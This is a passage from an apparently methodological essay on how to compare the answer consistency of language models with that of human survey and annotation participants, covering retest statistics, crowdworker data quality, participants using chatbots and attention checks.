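The method assumes that the question is equally reliable in every wave, that errors in one wave are unrelated to errors in another, and that change between the second and third waves depends only on people's views at the second. Memory violates the assumption about errors. If someone misreads a question, then remembers their answer and repeats it, the formula counts the mistake as their true view. The estimates are also noisy. Some of the stabilities for GSS questions are as high as 1.04, although no correlation can exceed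 1.

For about two thirds of the GSS questions that Park and colleagues scored and could match, the estimated stability over two years was 0.92 or more. If attitudes barely change in two years, few can change in two weeks, so most of the mismatches in a two-week retest must be error.

### From error rate to agreement

The 82% match that goes with a random error rate of e = 0.10 on yes-or-no questions comes from adding two cases. A person matches their earlier answer if they gave their usual answer both times, with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), or if they slipped both times, with probability e × e. So

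agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

At e = 0.10, the probability of giving the same answer twice is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Someone who gives the "wrong" answer only one time in ten still disagrees with themselves nearly one time in five, because the error can occur in either answer. Such errors can also make a person with coherent preferences look incoherent across several choices.

Running the formula backwards gives the error rate from the agreement A:

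e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

An 80% match on yes-or-no questions implies an error rate, e, of about 11%. In a two-wave study, this error rate includes any real changes of mind. With more than two options, agreement is slightly lower for the same e, because a person who errs both times can choose two different wrong answers. With five options and e = 0.10, agreement is 81% if every wrong answer is equally likely.

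Groups can have the same average agreement between repeated answers even when their errors are distributed differently. If everybody has an error rate of 10%, agreement is 82%. It is also 82% if 64% of people never make errors and the other 36% answer by tossing a coin. A researcher can tell these groups apart only by looking at each person's match rate over many questions.

### When agreement and correlation diverge

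Researchers report retest results either as agreement (the share of answers that match) or as a correlation. The same people can look much more consistent on one measure than on the other.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question twice, and each time each person has a 10% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer. If half of them usually say yes, agreement between the two rounds is 82% and the correlation is 0.64. If 950 of them usually say yes, agreement is still 82%, but the correlation falls to 0.25.

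In the library survey, about 95 of the people who usually say yes will say no by mistake, and 45 of the 50 real opponents will say no. About two thirds of the "no" answers are therefore mistakes, and a "no" in the first round is a poor predictor of a "no" in the second. The correlation falls because hardly anyone differs from the rest, which is also why reliability fell among people who felt much the same about their doctors. Psychologists call a version of this the reliability paradox, in which a laboratory task that affects nearly everyone in the same way gives a dependable average result but a poor retest correlation.

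Agreement can also be low when correlation is high. When 200 of Park and colleagues' participants answered 44 personality items twice, two weeks apart, they gave the same answer only 58% of the time, but their scores on the five personality traits correlated 0.88. Agreement counts a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a full mismatch. A trait score averages about nine items, so small changes up and down tend to cancel out.

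A retest of economic games in the same study shows how far the choice of score can stretch a result. Participants played five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later:

- The 200 participants made the same choice 53% of the time.
- Across people, within each game, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.44.
- Across the five games, within each person, it was 0.90 in the full sample.

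The last figure is so high mainly because the games use different scales. Anyone who offers more in one game than in another on both occasions scores well, even if they change every amount.

### How steady people are

The table gives the human figures. The intervals are two weeks, except that Toubia and colleagues' ran from two to four.

| Study | What people answered twice | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
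| Park and colleagues | GSS questions on facts and behaviour | Same answer | 85% |
| Park and colleagues | GSS questions on social and moral attitudes | Same answer | 79% |
| Park and colleagues | GSS questions on politics and voting | Same answer | 78% |
| Park and colleagues | GSS self-descriptions, such as happiness and social class | Same answer | 76% |
| Park and colleagues | Personality items with five options | Same answer | 57% |
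| Park and colleagues | Five money games (200 people) | Same choice | 53% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 17 experiments and pricing tasks | Match or closeness | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven versions of two personality tests | Correlation | 0.72 to 0.93 |

People don't repeat even facts about themselves perfectly. A person's work history and upbringing rarely change in two weeks, so the inconsistency in those answers sets a minimum for the error in the other rows.

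The 82% from Toubia and colleagues looks like the 82% that a 10% error rate produces, but the resemblance is a coincidence. They scored yes-or-no answers as matching or not. For numerical answers they used

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers / range of the scale)

One way to score repeated slider answers is to subtract the distance between them, as a fraction of the scale, from 1. Someone who moves a slider from 60 to 40 on a 100-point scale then scores 0.80, compared with 0 under exact matching. Two random slider positions are a third of the scale apart on average, so someone who answers at random would score about 0.67, compared with 0.50 on a yes-or-no question. An average over both kinds of question can't be converted back into an error rate.

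People were least consistent in the money games, even though the payments gave them a reason to think. Their first and second choices, made two weeks apart, differed by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the group's average choice for everyone is off by 0.28 on average, so a person's first choice predicts their second only modestly better than the group average does.

### Steady groups made of unsteady people

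Some studies check their human data with something like a retest, but use new people. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked 25 to 30 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely one event was to follow another, such as crops dying after a drought. They asked each of eight models the same question 30 times. The models' ratings almost never varied as much as the people's. Like the study of federal judges, this compares repeated answers from one model with answers from many different people.

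To test whether their human ratings were reproducible, Kamath and colleagues gave 30 of the 210 items to 30 new people. The average ratings from the old and new groups correlated 0.98. That supports the averages, but says little about whether any one person would give the same rating again, because averaging removes most of the individual error. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n people is

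reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

where R is the reliability of one person's ratings. With n = 28, an R of only 0.64 is enough to produce 0.98.

Park and colleagues' data show the same thing over time. Between the two rounds, people changed their answers to GSS questions 21% of the time, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall distribution of answers to a typical question moved by about two percentage points.

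### Simulated people who repeat themselves

Park and colleagues most directly compare a model's repeat consistency with people's. Each of their 1,052 participants talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered surveys and played games. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, the transcript of each person's interview and had it answer as that person. They ran the whole simulation a second time for 200 participants.

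| Measure | Simulation, run twice | The same 200 people, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| GSS questions, same answer | 96% | 80% |
| Personality items, same answer | 92% | 58% |
| Personality traits, correlation | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Money games, same choice | 89% | 53% |
| Money games, correlation | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The simulations were much more consistent than people in every row, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. For personality, the gap is 34 points when measured by matching answers and 0.10 when measured by trait correlation.

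The two columns also come from different kinds of retest. The second run of the simulation used identical settings, so the model received the same transcript and questions, and nothing had happened to it in between. The people answered again after two weeks, when they had slept differently, the news had changed, and they remembered their first answers only partly, if at all. The second round ran from 20 June to 2 August 2024, so some of them answered political questions after Joe Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race. They also saw the personality items in random order. An immediate rerun measures how much a model's answers vary under identical conditions, which can't be tested in a person.

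Real changes of mind over two weeks are probably small, as the three-wave estimates suggest. Most of the human inconsistency comes from people reacting to circumstances that have little to do with the question. The model's rerun left out the equivalent circumstances, so it would be fairer to include them, and a mistake to subtract real changes of mind only from the human figure.

A simulation that predicts people well should also repeat itself often. If a participant would say "agree" on 70% of occasions and "disagree" on the rest, their own two answers would match 58% of the time. A simulation that always said "agree" would match itself 100% of the time, and "agree" would also be the best single guess about them. High repeat consistency therefore doesn't mean that the model has copied how settled the person is. In the money games, the simulated choices had less than half the spread of the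 real ones, which also makes them easier to repeat.

Asking the model for probabilities can recover the missing uncertainty. Park and colleagues did this with simulations of 200 people, collecting a probability for each answer option. The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that options given a 70% chance turned out to be the person's answer about 70% of the time. Researchers could draw answers from these probabilities to make simulated people vary their answers as real people do.

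Simulations are not more consistent than people with every model. In an earlier version of the study, Park and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. When its simulations were rerun for 100 participants, they gave the same GSS answer twice 79% of the time, slightly less than the 81% for people. The prompt was also different, because GPT-4o had to reason through every answer option before choosing, so the newer model alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the same research group, with the same participants and much the same questions, could have reported that simulations are either more consistent than people or slightly less so, depending on the model and prompt.

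### Retesting a model fairly

A model's retest should start in a new session and vary the order of the questions, small details of wording, and what came before in the conversation, since these also vary for people.

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports such a test on 25 open-source models. The models answered two standard personality questionnaires one item at a time within a single conversation, in 250 random orders. The temperature was set to 0 so that random sampling would not affect the results. Changing the order alone shifted the scores. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

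Tosato and colleagues treat this as a serious instability and contrast it with people's relatively stable views of themselves, but they didn't retest any people. An answer has a standard deviation of 0.3 if it moves by one point in one run out of ten. In Park and colleagues' study, people changed 43% of their answers to similar items, each by at least one point, which implies a standard deviation of at least 0.46. The comparison is rough because Tosato and colleagues included a second questionnaire and reshuffled the questions between runs, whereas people were retested after two weeks. Still, it gives no reason to think that the largest models were less steady than people.

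Their other tests affected large and small models differently:

- Rewording the items increased the variation beyond what reordering had caused, but clearly so only in the four models with 50 billion parameters or more.
- Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made those four models steadier and the 19 smaller ones less steady.
- Having a model reason before answering mostly increased the variation. This test ran at a temperature of 0.6 and included two Claude models.

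Sending each item separately removes order effects, because the conversation history contains no earlier items to influence the answer. That choice would have made the small models look better and the large ones look worse.

One wording is rarely enough to show which questions a model finds hard. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put 2,365 school science questions to 15 models under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. The reliability of a single combination in showing which questions a model finds hard ranged from 0.04 to 0.65. Some models with good overall accuracy were unstable by this measure, so a steady average score doesn't guarantee consistent answers to individual questions.

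Researchers also need a rule for handling refusals and invalid answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, a small Chinese model, ChatGLM3-6B, refused to answer many items on some reworded questionnaires, which lowered its scores and inflated their variance. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes chose option C when only A and B were offered. Tosato and colleagues discarded a whole run if it contained one invalid answer. The consistency figure depends on the rule, and researchers should apply the same rule to people who skip questions.

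### Checking the study that favoured people

Wang and colleagues had only a correlation for people, but they wrote that the variance for individual people "approached zero". A retest correlation can't support that without a measure of how much the people differed from one another, because

error variance = total variance × (1 − retest correlation)

On the main questionnaire, a trait score is the sum of 12 items and ranges from 12 to 60. People's extraversion scores correlated 0.889 across the two weeks. If those scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, for illustration, the total variance would be 64 and the error variance 7.1. Across 100 runs, the variance of extraversion scores was 5.1 for GPT-4o and 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, so people would fall between the two models. If the standard deviation were 6, people's error variance would be 4.0 and they would be more consistent than both models.

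The sample makes the spread especially uncertain. All 60 participants were between 18 and 30 and had a university education, which would tend to make them alike. But Wang and colleagues selected 30 extraverts and 30 introverts, which may have widened the differences in extraversion. The study is good evidence that small models of that generation were erratic, but it leaves unclear whether people were steadier than the larger models.

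### Demanding the same answer every time

A stricter test counts a question as consistent only if every attempt gives the same answer. Scores on such a test fall as the number of attempts rises, for people and models alike. With an error rate of e on a yes-or-no question, the chance that N answers all match is

(1 − e)ᴺ + eᴺ

If a person answering a two-option question has a probability e = 0.10 of departing from their usual answer on each independent attempt, all their answers will match 82% of the time over two attempts, 73% over three and 35% over ten. A model's score over ten runs therefore can't be compared with a person's score over two.

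*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, now old, by running each one ten times on the same questions. At temperature 0, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. The 50% figure is low partly because all ten answers must match. If slips were spread evenly over the questions, GPT-4o would need to depart from its usual answer only about 7% of the time to produce that figure, and any two runs would match 87% of the time.

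*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google researchers that scores correctness strictly, has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants, all meant to be easy for people. Given several tries at each question, the 18 models could solve nearly all of them, but their answers were substantially inconsistent across tries and when small surface details changed. The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped only a little.

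People can easily solve these questions, but that doesn't tell us how they would score under the same rule. Someone who gets 98% of the questions right, with slips at random, would get all four variants right 92% of the time. If they answered each variant three times, they would get all twelve answers right only 78% of the time. To say that the models fall short of human consistency here, researchers would need to test the same people on every variant more than once and fail them for a single mistake.

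## Choosing the people to compare with

Researchers should choose the people to compare with a model based on the claim they want to test. If a company wants to know whether a chatbot can replace the crowdworkers who label its data, it should compare the chatbot with those crowdworkers. If researchers want to say that a model is more consistent than people in general, they need a sample of ordinary adults. To test whether a model can replace research assistants, they need trained coders who have practised applying the same written rules and discussed their mistakes, and to test whether it can match radiologists, they need radiologists. To say that a model has passed the limit of human consistency, they have to test people at their best, when they are rested and practised and have as much time as they want.

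A result for one group doesn't apply to the others. A model that is more consistent than crowdworkers may be a good replacement for them and still be less consistent than a trained team. A model that is only as consistent as experts may be doing very well, because experts disagree about hard cases too.

### The same people, fast and slow

The same group of people can set a low or a high benchmark, depending on how they are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people 960 two-choice questions about images. Some images stayed on screen for 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist, and others until the participant moved on. The question appeared either before the image or only after it. Online participants got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time.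 Of the 20 models tested, 13 scored higher than people in the harder condition and six did in the easier one.

People's agreement with each other changed too. On a kappa scale, one participant's agreement with the majority of the others was 0.37 after a glimpse and 0.63 when participants saw the question first and had no time limit. So a researcher who hurried participants would have found them less accurate and less consistent.

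Kang and colleagues don't treat the unhurried condition as the limit of human performance, because participants couldn't zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark with small targets in large images, their participants scored 60.6% at best, against a published human score of 98.95%. The comparison is rough because the published score covers the full benchmark in its original format, but those differences probably don't explain the whole 38-point gap.

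The term "ordinary people" also needs defining. In Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, 321 Prolific participants judged whether posts from six Reddit communities, such as veterans and mothers, expressed distress. Some raters belonged to the community and knew where the post came from. Their odds of agreeing with the community's overall verdict were 1.18 times those of outsiders who didn't know the source. If outsiders agreed 70% of the time, insiders would agree about 73% of the time. The effect is small and varied between communities, but it would matter in a study that reports a model leading by two or three points.

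### Where to find ordinary adults

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, recruited 2,729 Americans from four commercial sources (Mechanical Turk, Prolific, the recruitment company CloudResearch and the survey company Qualtrics) and a pool of undergraduates who took part for course credit. They judged quality by whether participants passed attention checks, followed instructions, remembered earlier information, gave meaningful answers and worked slowly enough to have read the questions. People from Prolific and CloudResearch did better than the other three groups.

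Douglas and colleagues then worked out what each good respondent had cost them:

| Source | People recruited | Cost per good respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 496 | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 505 | $2.00 |
| Mechanical Turk | 500 | $4.36 |
| Qualtrics | 575 | $8.17 |
| Undergraduates | 653 | $0, but the slowest to collect |

Participants on Mechanical Turk earned $0.96 and Amazon charged a 20% fee, so each participant cost about $1.15. The cost per good respondent was $4.36, so only about 26% of participants were good. By the same calculation, with Prolific's 30% fee, about two thirds of its participants were good.

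The participants' ages also differed by source. The Qualtrics participants averaged 64 years old and the undergraduates 19, while the other three groups averaged between 37 and 42. A researcher who switches from students to a Qualtrics panel changes the sample's average age by 45 years, as well as how diligent the participants are.

Some research comparing recruitment platforms comes from the companies that run them. Douglas and colleagues, who have no ties to any platform, describe a dispute in which a team that included Prolific's chief executive ranked Prolific first. CloudResearch staff replied that the team had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters, and the team later added a second study with the filters on.

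Testing people in a laboratory doesn't remove all bad data either. *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research* compared performance on one memory task among University of Geneva students, some tested in the lab and some online, and online participants from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The lab students were the benchmark, and 87.6% of their response patterns met every quality criterion. Data quality depended more on who was tested than on whether they were tested in the lab or online.

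### Opposite statements, same answer

*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) reports a test of consistency using 27 pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so their answers should correlate negatively. Most pairs did among 100 participants on Prolific and 100 on CloudResearch's Connect, but on Mechanical Turk more than 96% of the pairs correlated positively.

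The correlation between opposite statements turns positive because many careless participants pick the same answer repeatedly or switch between "agree" and "strongly agree". Random clicking would only pull it towards zero. Kay also looked at each person separately and found that about 48% of an unfiltered sample of 400 Mechanical Turk workers tended to answer opposite statements similarly, compared with 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific.

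A minority of such participants can hide everyone else's coherence. Suppose a pair of opposite statements correlates at −0.6 among careful people and +0.9 among those who repeat one answer, and the two groups have the same average and spread. The correlation in the mixed sample is the weighted average of the two. With 40% careless participants it is

0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0

A researcher with that sample would conclude that people have no coherent view of how talkative they are, even though 60% of the sample answered sensibly. Almost any model would look more coherent than the people in that sample.

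Kay tried the usual remedies. Of a further 600 workers who had each completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, about 43% still answered opposite statements alike. Dropping participants who failed common tests for carelessness didn't solve the problem either. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that academic researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes, whatever the quality of their work. Approval rates may therefore be a weak filter, since careless workers can keep high ones.

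Cuskley and Sulik (2024) disagree in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, arguing that Mechanical Turk disappoints researchers who underestimate how much labour and expertise good online data require. They may be right about what a skilled team could achieve, but Kay deliberately tested what an average researcher would do, which is a better guide to a published comparison that doesn't describe any special effort.

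Moore and colleagues found people less consistent than language models on controversial topics, but they also recruited on Mechanical Turk. Their entry requirements were stricter than Kay's, so their data may have been better. The human part of their study would still be worth repeating on another platform.

### Crowdworkers against experts

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of people can change the result of a comparison with models. The task was to say whether a short text was factually consistent with a source text, for instance whether a summary kept to what an article said. Three crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk labelled each of 400 examples, and four models, all now old, labelled 640. Two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, labelled 222 harder examples, on which the models had disagreed with the existing label.

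The table gives Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Raters | All examples | Harder examples |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Two experts, working separately | – | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | – | 0.85 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, four wordings of the prompt | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The four models were far more consistent than the crowdworkers but somewhat less consistent than the experts on the harder examples. GPT-4's higher figures measure how consistently one model answered four paraphrases of the prompt, and the human results include no equivalent measure.

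The crowdworkers' 0.07 also comes from cleaned data. Before calculating it, Nahum and colleagues read every submission and rejected 49%, mostly for meaningless or copied explanations.

The study deliberately used ordinary crowdworkers, some with as few as 50 approved tasks. A different dataset of summary ratings came from workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks. Krippendorff's alpha in that dataset was 0.50 among the crowdworkers, 0.58 among experts and 0.58 between two models, so the models' lead over crowdworkers had nearly disappeared. But the crowdworkers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so the crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well about something other than what the experts were judging.

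### Recent models and careful coders

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. They took sorting tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage from a United Nations speech treats climate change as a security issue. Thirteen models, 165 crowdworkers from Connect and the three authors, who are PhD students, all worked from the same written rules. The authors did no training for the task and didn't discuss difficult cases, so that they wouldn't know anything the models didn't.

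In the seven tasks where the three authors agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest, Mistral 7B, agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the authors' alpha was only 0.28, and those models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models thus agreed more with the authors on tasks where the authors agreed more with each other. Crowdworkers agreed with the authors less than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 against 0.33 on a subset of 20 texts per task.

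For two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five political scientists who work on the subjects concerned. They chose ten texts per task on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least, then counted how often two members of the same group gave the same label:

| Group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
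| The three authors | 93% | 60% |
| Models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

The models' agreement decided which texts went into which column, which partly determined the models' figures, so the human figures are more informative. On the easier texts, a researcher who had hired only crowdworkers would report that models were far more consistent than people, 99% to 60%. One who had hired experts would report that models were ahead by six points on the easier texts and behind by three on the harder ones. The crowdworkers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did on the harder texts, but this is unlikely to mean that they read them better.

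None of this shows that models match a trained coding team. Nakamura and colleagues say that their own agreement probably understates what trained coders would achieve. The original labellers of two datasets in Nahum and colleagues' study trained through two pilot rounds and reported agreement of about 0.70.

Clearer instructions can partly substitute for training. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, with sharper definitions and guidance on mixed cases, the alpha among themselves rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Among crowdworkers it rose from 0.05 to 0.36. After the rewrite, several recent models also agreed with the authors at 0.54 or better, though two small models did worse. Vague instructions can therefore make attentive people look inconsistent, so a study should settle its instructions before making comparisons.

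### Participants who use AI

Some paid participants now have a chatbot answer for them. Nahum and colleagues cite 2023 research by Veselovsky and colleagues, which found that crowdworkers widely used language models for tasks that involved producing text. The share of AI-assisted answers probably varies with the platform, the pay and the task, and a finding from 2023 is a poor guide to 2026 because the tools are much better.

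Careless participants make people look less coherent than they are. Participants who use AI can make them look more consistent, and more like the model. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question two people give the same answer 60% of the time, a person and a model match 65% of the time, and two runs of the model match 95% of the time. If 30% of the participants pass on the model's answer, agreement within the "human" group becomes

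0.7² × 60% + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 65% + 0.3² × 95% ≈ 65%

The model's apparent agreement with people rises further, from 65% to 74%, so a researcher would conclude that the model represents people better than it does. The model's lead in consistency would also shrink, for a reason unrelated to how consistent people are. In a sample with both careless and AI-assisted participants, the two errors may partly cancel, but nobody could tell from the totals by how much.

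Ordinary checks offer limited protection because language models follow written instructions well and can pass an attention check. Nakamura and colleagues blocked copying and pasting, added a hidden question that only bots would see, and used bot detection in addition to the platform's own screening. These steps make cheating harder but do not rule it out. In their data, the models almost always agreed with each other on the easier texts. The crowdworkers matched the models on only 68% of those texts, so most of them were probably not copying a good chatbot's answers.

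### How studies describe their human groups

Readers often can't find out which people a study used. Kang and colleagues examined the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only 21 of those gave the number of participants. One report mentioned a time limit, and one mentioned the screen resolution. In their own experiment, viewing conditions changed people's accuracy by 14 points, so when a report omits those conditions, readers can't tell whether a model outscored people who were hurrying.

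Research on text is little better. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people had judged long AI-written texts. The median paper gave information on seven of 20 points, even though any information at all counted.

| Information about the human judges | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 85% |
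| Number of judges | 77% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| Where the judges came from | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Whether any data were filtered out | 6% |

The typical paper that reported its number of judges had three. Among papers that described their judges, 13% used the paper's own authors, who may know which answer supports their argument. Many of these human judgements are now used to check whether a model can do the judging, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting in the papers that do this. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, by Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, surveyed 64 studies in which people looked for invented claims in AI-written text, and found substantial differences in what the studies counted and how they counted it.

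When a study leaves out details, readers can't tell whether a low human figure reflects people's judgement or poor-quality data from Mechanical Turk. But as Kang and colleagues point out, missing details don't prove that the study was careless.

### What to report about the sample

Mei and colleagues argue that most of the essentials fit in one paragraph, and they supply a model paragraph about their own study. Its figure for agreement on yes-or-no questions is 73%, while their methods section gives 81%, so even careful authors should check such a summary against the analysis. A comparison of consistency needs at least the following:

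- The group the claim is about, and why these participants can stand for it. "Humans" is too vague, and "experts" should come with the qualification that makes them expert.
- The platform, the dates, the pay and the entry requirements, including any quality filters that the researchers switched on or off.
- How many people started, finished and stayed in the analysis, with the rule for each exclusion and the result before and after. If the authors did the judging, the report should say so.
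- What participants saw and could do: the instructions, any training or discussion, time limits, question order, and whether they could look things up.
- How many people answered each question, how many questions each person answered, and whether anyone answered the same question twice.
- What the researchers did to prevent or detect AI use, and what they told participants about it.

Researchers can also publish every individual answer with an anonymous code for the participant, as Kang and colleagues plan to do with their 35,136 trials. Other people can then drop the suspicious participants and see whether the model is still ahead.

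## Screening out inattentive participants

Researchers who use attention checks need a rule for deciding whose answers to drop. That rule can determine whether people or a model appear more consistent, because careless answers can make people look more or less consistent than they are. In recent AI studies, the share of participants who failed attention checks ranged from 1% to 76%.

### Carelessness can raise or lower consistency

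Suppose attentive people answer a yes-or-no question twice and match their own answer 82% of the time, which is what a random error rate of 10% produces. Now suppose that 20% of the sample click at random. Those people match themselves half the time, so agreement across the whole sample is

0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 76%

If the careless 20% answer "yes" to everything instead, they match themselves every time:

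0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 86%

A model that matched itself 80% of the time would seem more consistent than the sample with random clickers and less consistent than the sample with yes-sayers, although the attentive people are equally consistent in both. If half of the attentive people usually say yes, their test-retest correlation is 0.64. Adding random clickers lowers the sample's correlation to 0.51, and adding yes-sayers raises it to 0.70.

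The effects of the two kinds of carelessness on agreement can also cancel out. If 7% of the sample click at random and 13% always say yes, agreement is back at 82%, and nobody could tell from that figure that a fifth of the sample wasn't reading.

Inattentive participants can also distort coherence scores. Psychologists often report a questionnaire's internal consistency, which rises as people's answers to its different items correlate more strongly. *Insufficient Effort Responding* (Huang, Liu and Bowling, 2015) showed that careless answers can strengthen these correlations, rather than weaken them, when attentive people's answers lie near one end of the scale. Random clickers' answers average near the middle, so they differ from attentive people's answers on every item, which makes the items correlate more strongly.

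A questionnaire might ask people to rate ten statements about dishonesty at work from 1 to 5. Attentive people mostly deny being dishonest, so their average is 1.5, with a variance of 0.5 on each item and a correlation of 0.2 between any two items. The ten items then have an internal consistency of 0.71, by the formula for the reliability of an average. If a fifth of the sample click at random, with an average of 3 and a variance of 2, the correlation between items rises to 0.38 and internal consistency to 0.86. If the attentive people had averaged 3 instead, the same random responses would have lowered internal consistency from 0.71 to 0.53.

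### What each check catches and misses

The simplest attention check, the instructed-response item, tells participants which answer to choose. Kung (2018) reports that such items have been very successful at screening out careless respondents. Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale passes one item in five, though, so a single item isn't enough. Using three items and dropping anyone who misses one removes more than 99% of random clickers. If attentive people miss 5% of these items, this rule also removes 14% of them. Allowing one miss keeps nearly all the attentive people but lets through about 10% of the random clickers. Under either rule, passing an item shows only that the participant read that item.

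An instructional manipulation check hides the instruction in a longer text. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced it in *Instructional manipulation checks* (2009) to find participants who don't follow instructions. The item looks like an ordinary question, such as a paragraph about leisure above a list of hobbies, but the paragraph tells readers to ignore the list and click on the title. Oppenheimer and colleagues showed that including such a check can increase an experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, because people who skip the instructions add noise. The check suits studies that put crucial information in a long passage. In other studies it can be too strict, since a person may skip a dull preamble and still answer the questions carefully. People who take many surveys may also recognise the trick.

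Reading-time limits either make people wait before they answer or drop answers that came too fast. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) made raters wait a quarter of the time it takes to read the text at 250 words a minute. That was about 20 seconds for their typical 340-word item, which takes about 82 seconds to read in full. The median rater spent 49 seconds, so the limit prevented instant answers but not skimming. A time limit also can't catch someone who leaves the page open while doing something else.

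Contradictory item pairs, such as the "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" that Kay used on Mechanical Turk, catch people who give the same answer to everything. But in a study of consistency, dropping people who contradict themselves is circular. An attentive person with a 10% error rate contradicts themselves on 18% of yes-or-no pairs, and 63% of such people will contradict themselves at least once over five pairs. Dropping them all would remove most of the attentive sample, and the people left would have a perfect record on those pairs because they were selected for it. It is safer to drop only people who contradict themselves on most pairs, and to measure consistency on other items.

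Checking for long runs of identical answers also catches people who pick one option all the way down the page, but it misses random clickers and people who alternate between two options. It can also flag honest people when every statement is worded in the same direction. For example, a patient who likes their doctor but has a 10% chance of mistakenly disagreeing with each of ten favourable statements will agree with all ten 35% of the time. A long run is good evidence of carelessness only if some of the statements have the opposite meaning to the others.

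Researchers can also track what participants do on the page. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked people to assign tasks to a human worker or an AI system. They dropped anyone who

- ticked a hidden checkbox, which a bot might find but a person wouldn't see
- failed a comprehension quiz three or more times
- spent a minute or more outside the study window
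- left the window five or more times
- hardly moved the mouse.

These rules catch bots and people who are busy with something else. They miss a participant who types the question into a chatbot on their phone, and wrongly exclude a careful participant who stops to answer five work messages.

Checks meant to keep out AI can also go out of date. Moore and colleagues asked participants to pick out a word by its position, because language models were bad at counting. That was sensible in 2024, but newer models may well pass.

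### Why failure rates differ so much

Two other studies are at opposite ends of the range. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people and an AI model answered the same questions about general knowledge, long documents and transcripts of possibly deceptive chatbots. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), people compared short AI-written hotel blurbs with the hotels' full descriptions and marked any errors.

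| Study | Participants | Check | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Prolific, experienced pool | Three simple items | 4 of 424 (1%) |
| Moore and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Pick out a given word from each question | 30 of 195 (15%) |
| Collins and colleagues, first experiment | Prolific | Quiz and behaviour tracking | 107 of 344 (31%) |
| Collins and colleagues, second experiment | Prolific | Quiz and behaviour tracking | 275 of 905 (30%) |
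| Botas and colleagues, ratings of chatbot replies | Prolific | Two checks, both required | 55% |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Prolific | Two blurbs as checks | 76% of 124 |

The pool of participants each study recruited from probably explains some of the spread. The platform can't explain it, because four of the five studies used Prolific. Xu and colleagues recruited from a group that Prolific had already vetted for work on testing AI models, and paid £15 an hour. Schmidtová and colleagues paid £8 an hour, plus £4.60 an hour for people who passed.

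Exclusion rates also depend on how strict the checks are. Xu and colleagues used simple factual and instruction-following items unrelated to the main task, which nearly anyone who was reading would pass. Their 1% exclusion rate shows that few people ignored the page altogether, but not that the rest thought hard about the questions. Their rule is also ambiguous, because excluding people who "failed to pass 1 out of 3 attention checks" could mean excluding those who missed any one check or only those who missed all three. Collins and colleagues deliberately made their rules strict to guard against bots, and counted behaviour that the other studies didn't measure.

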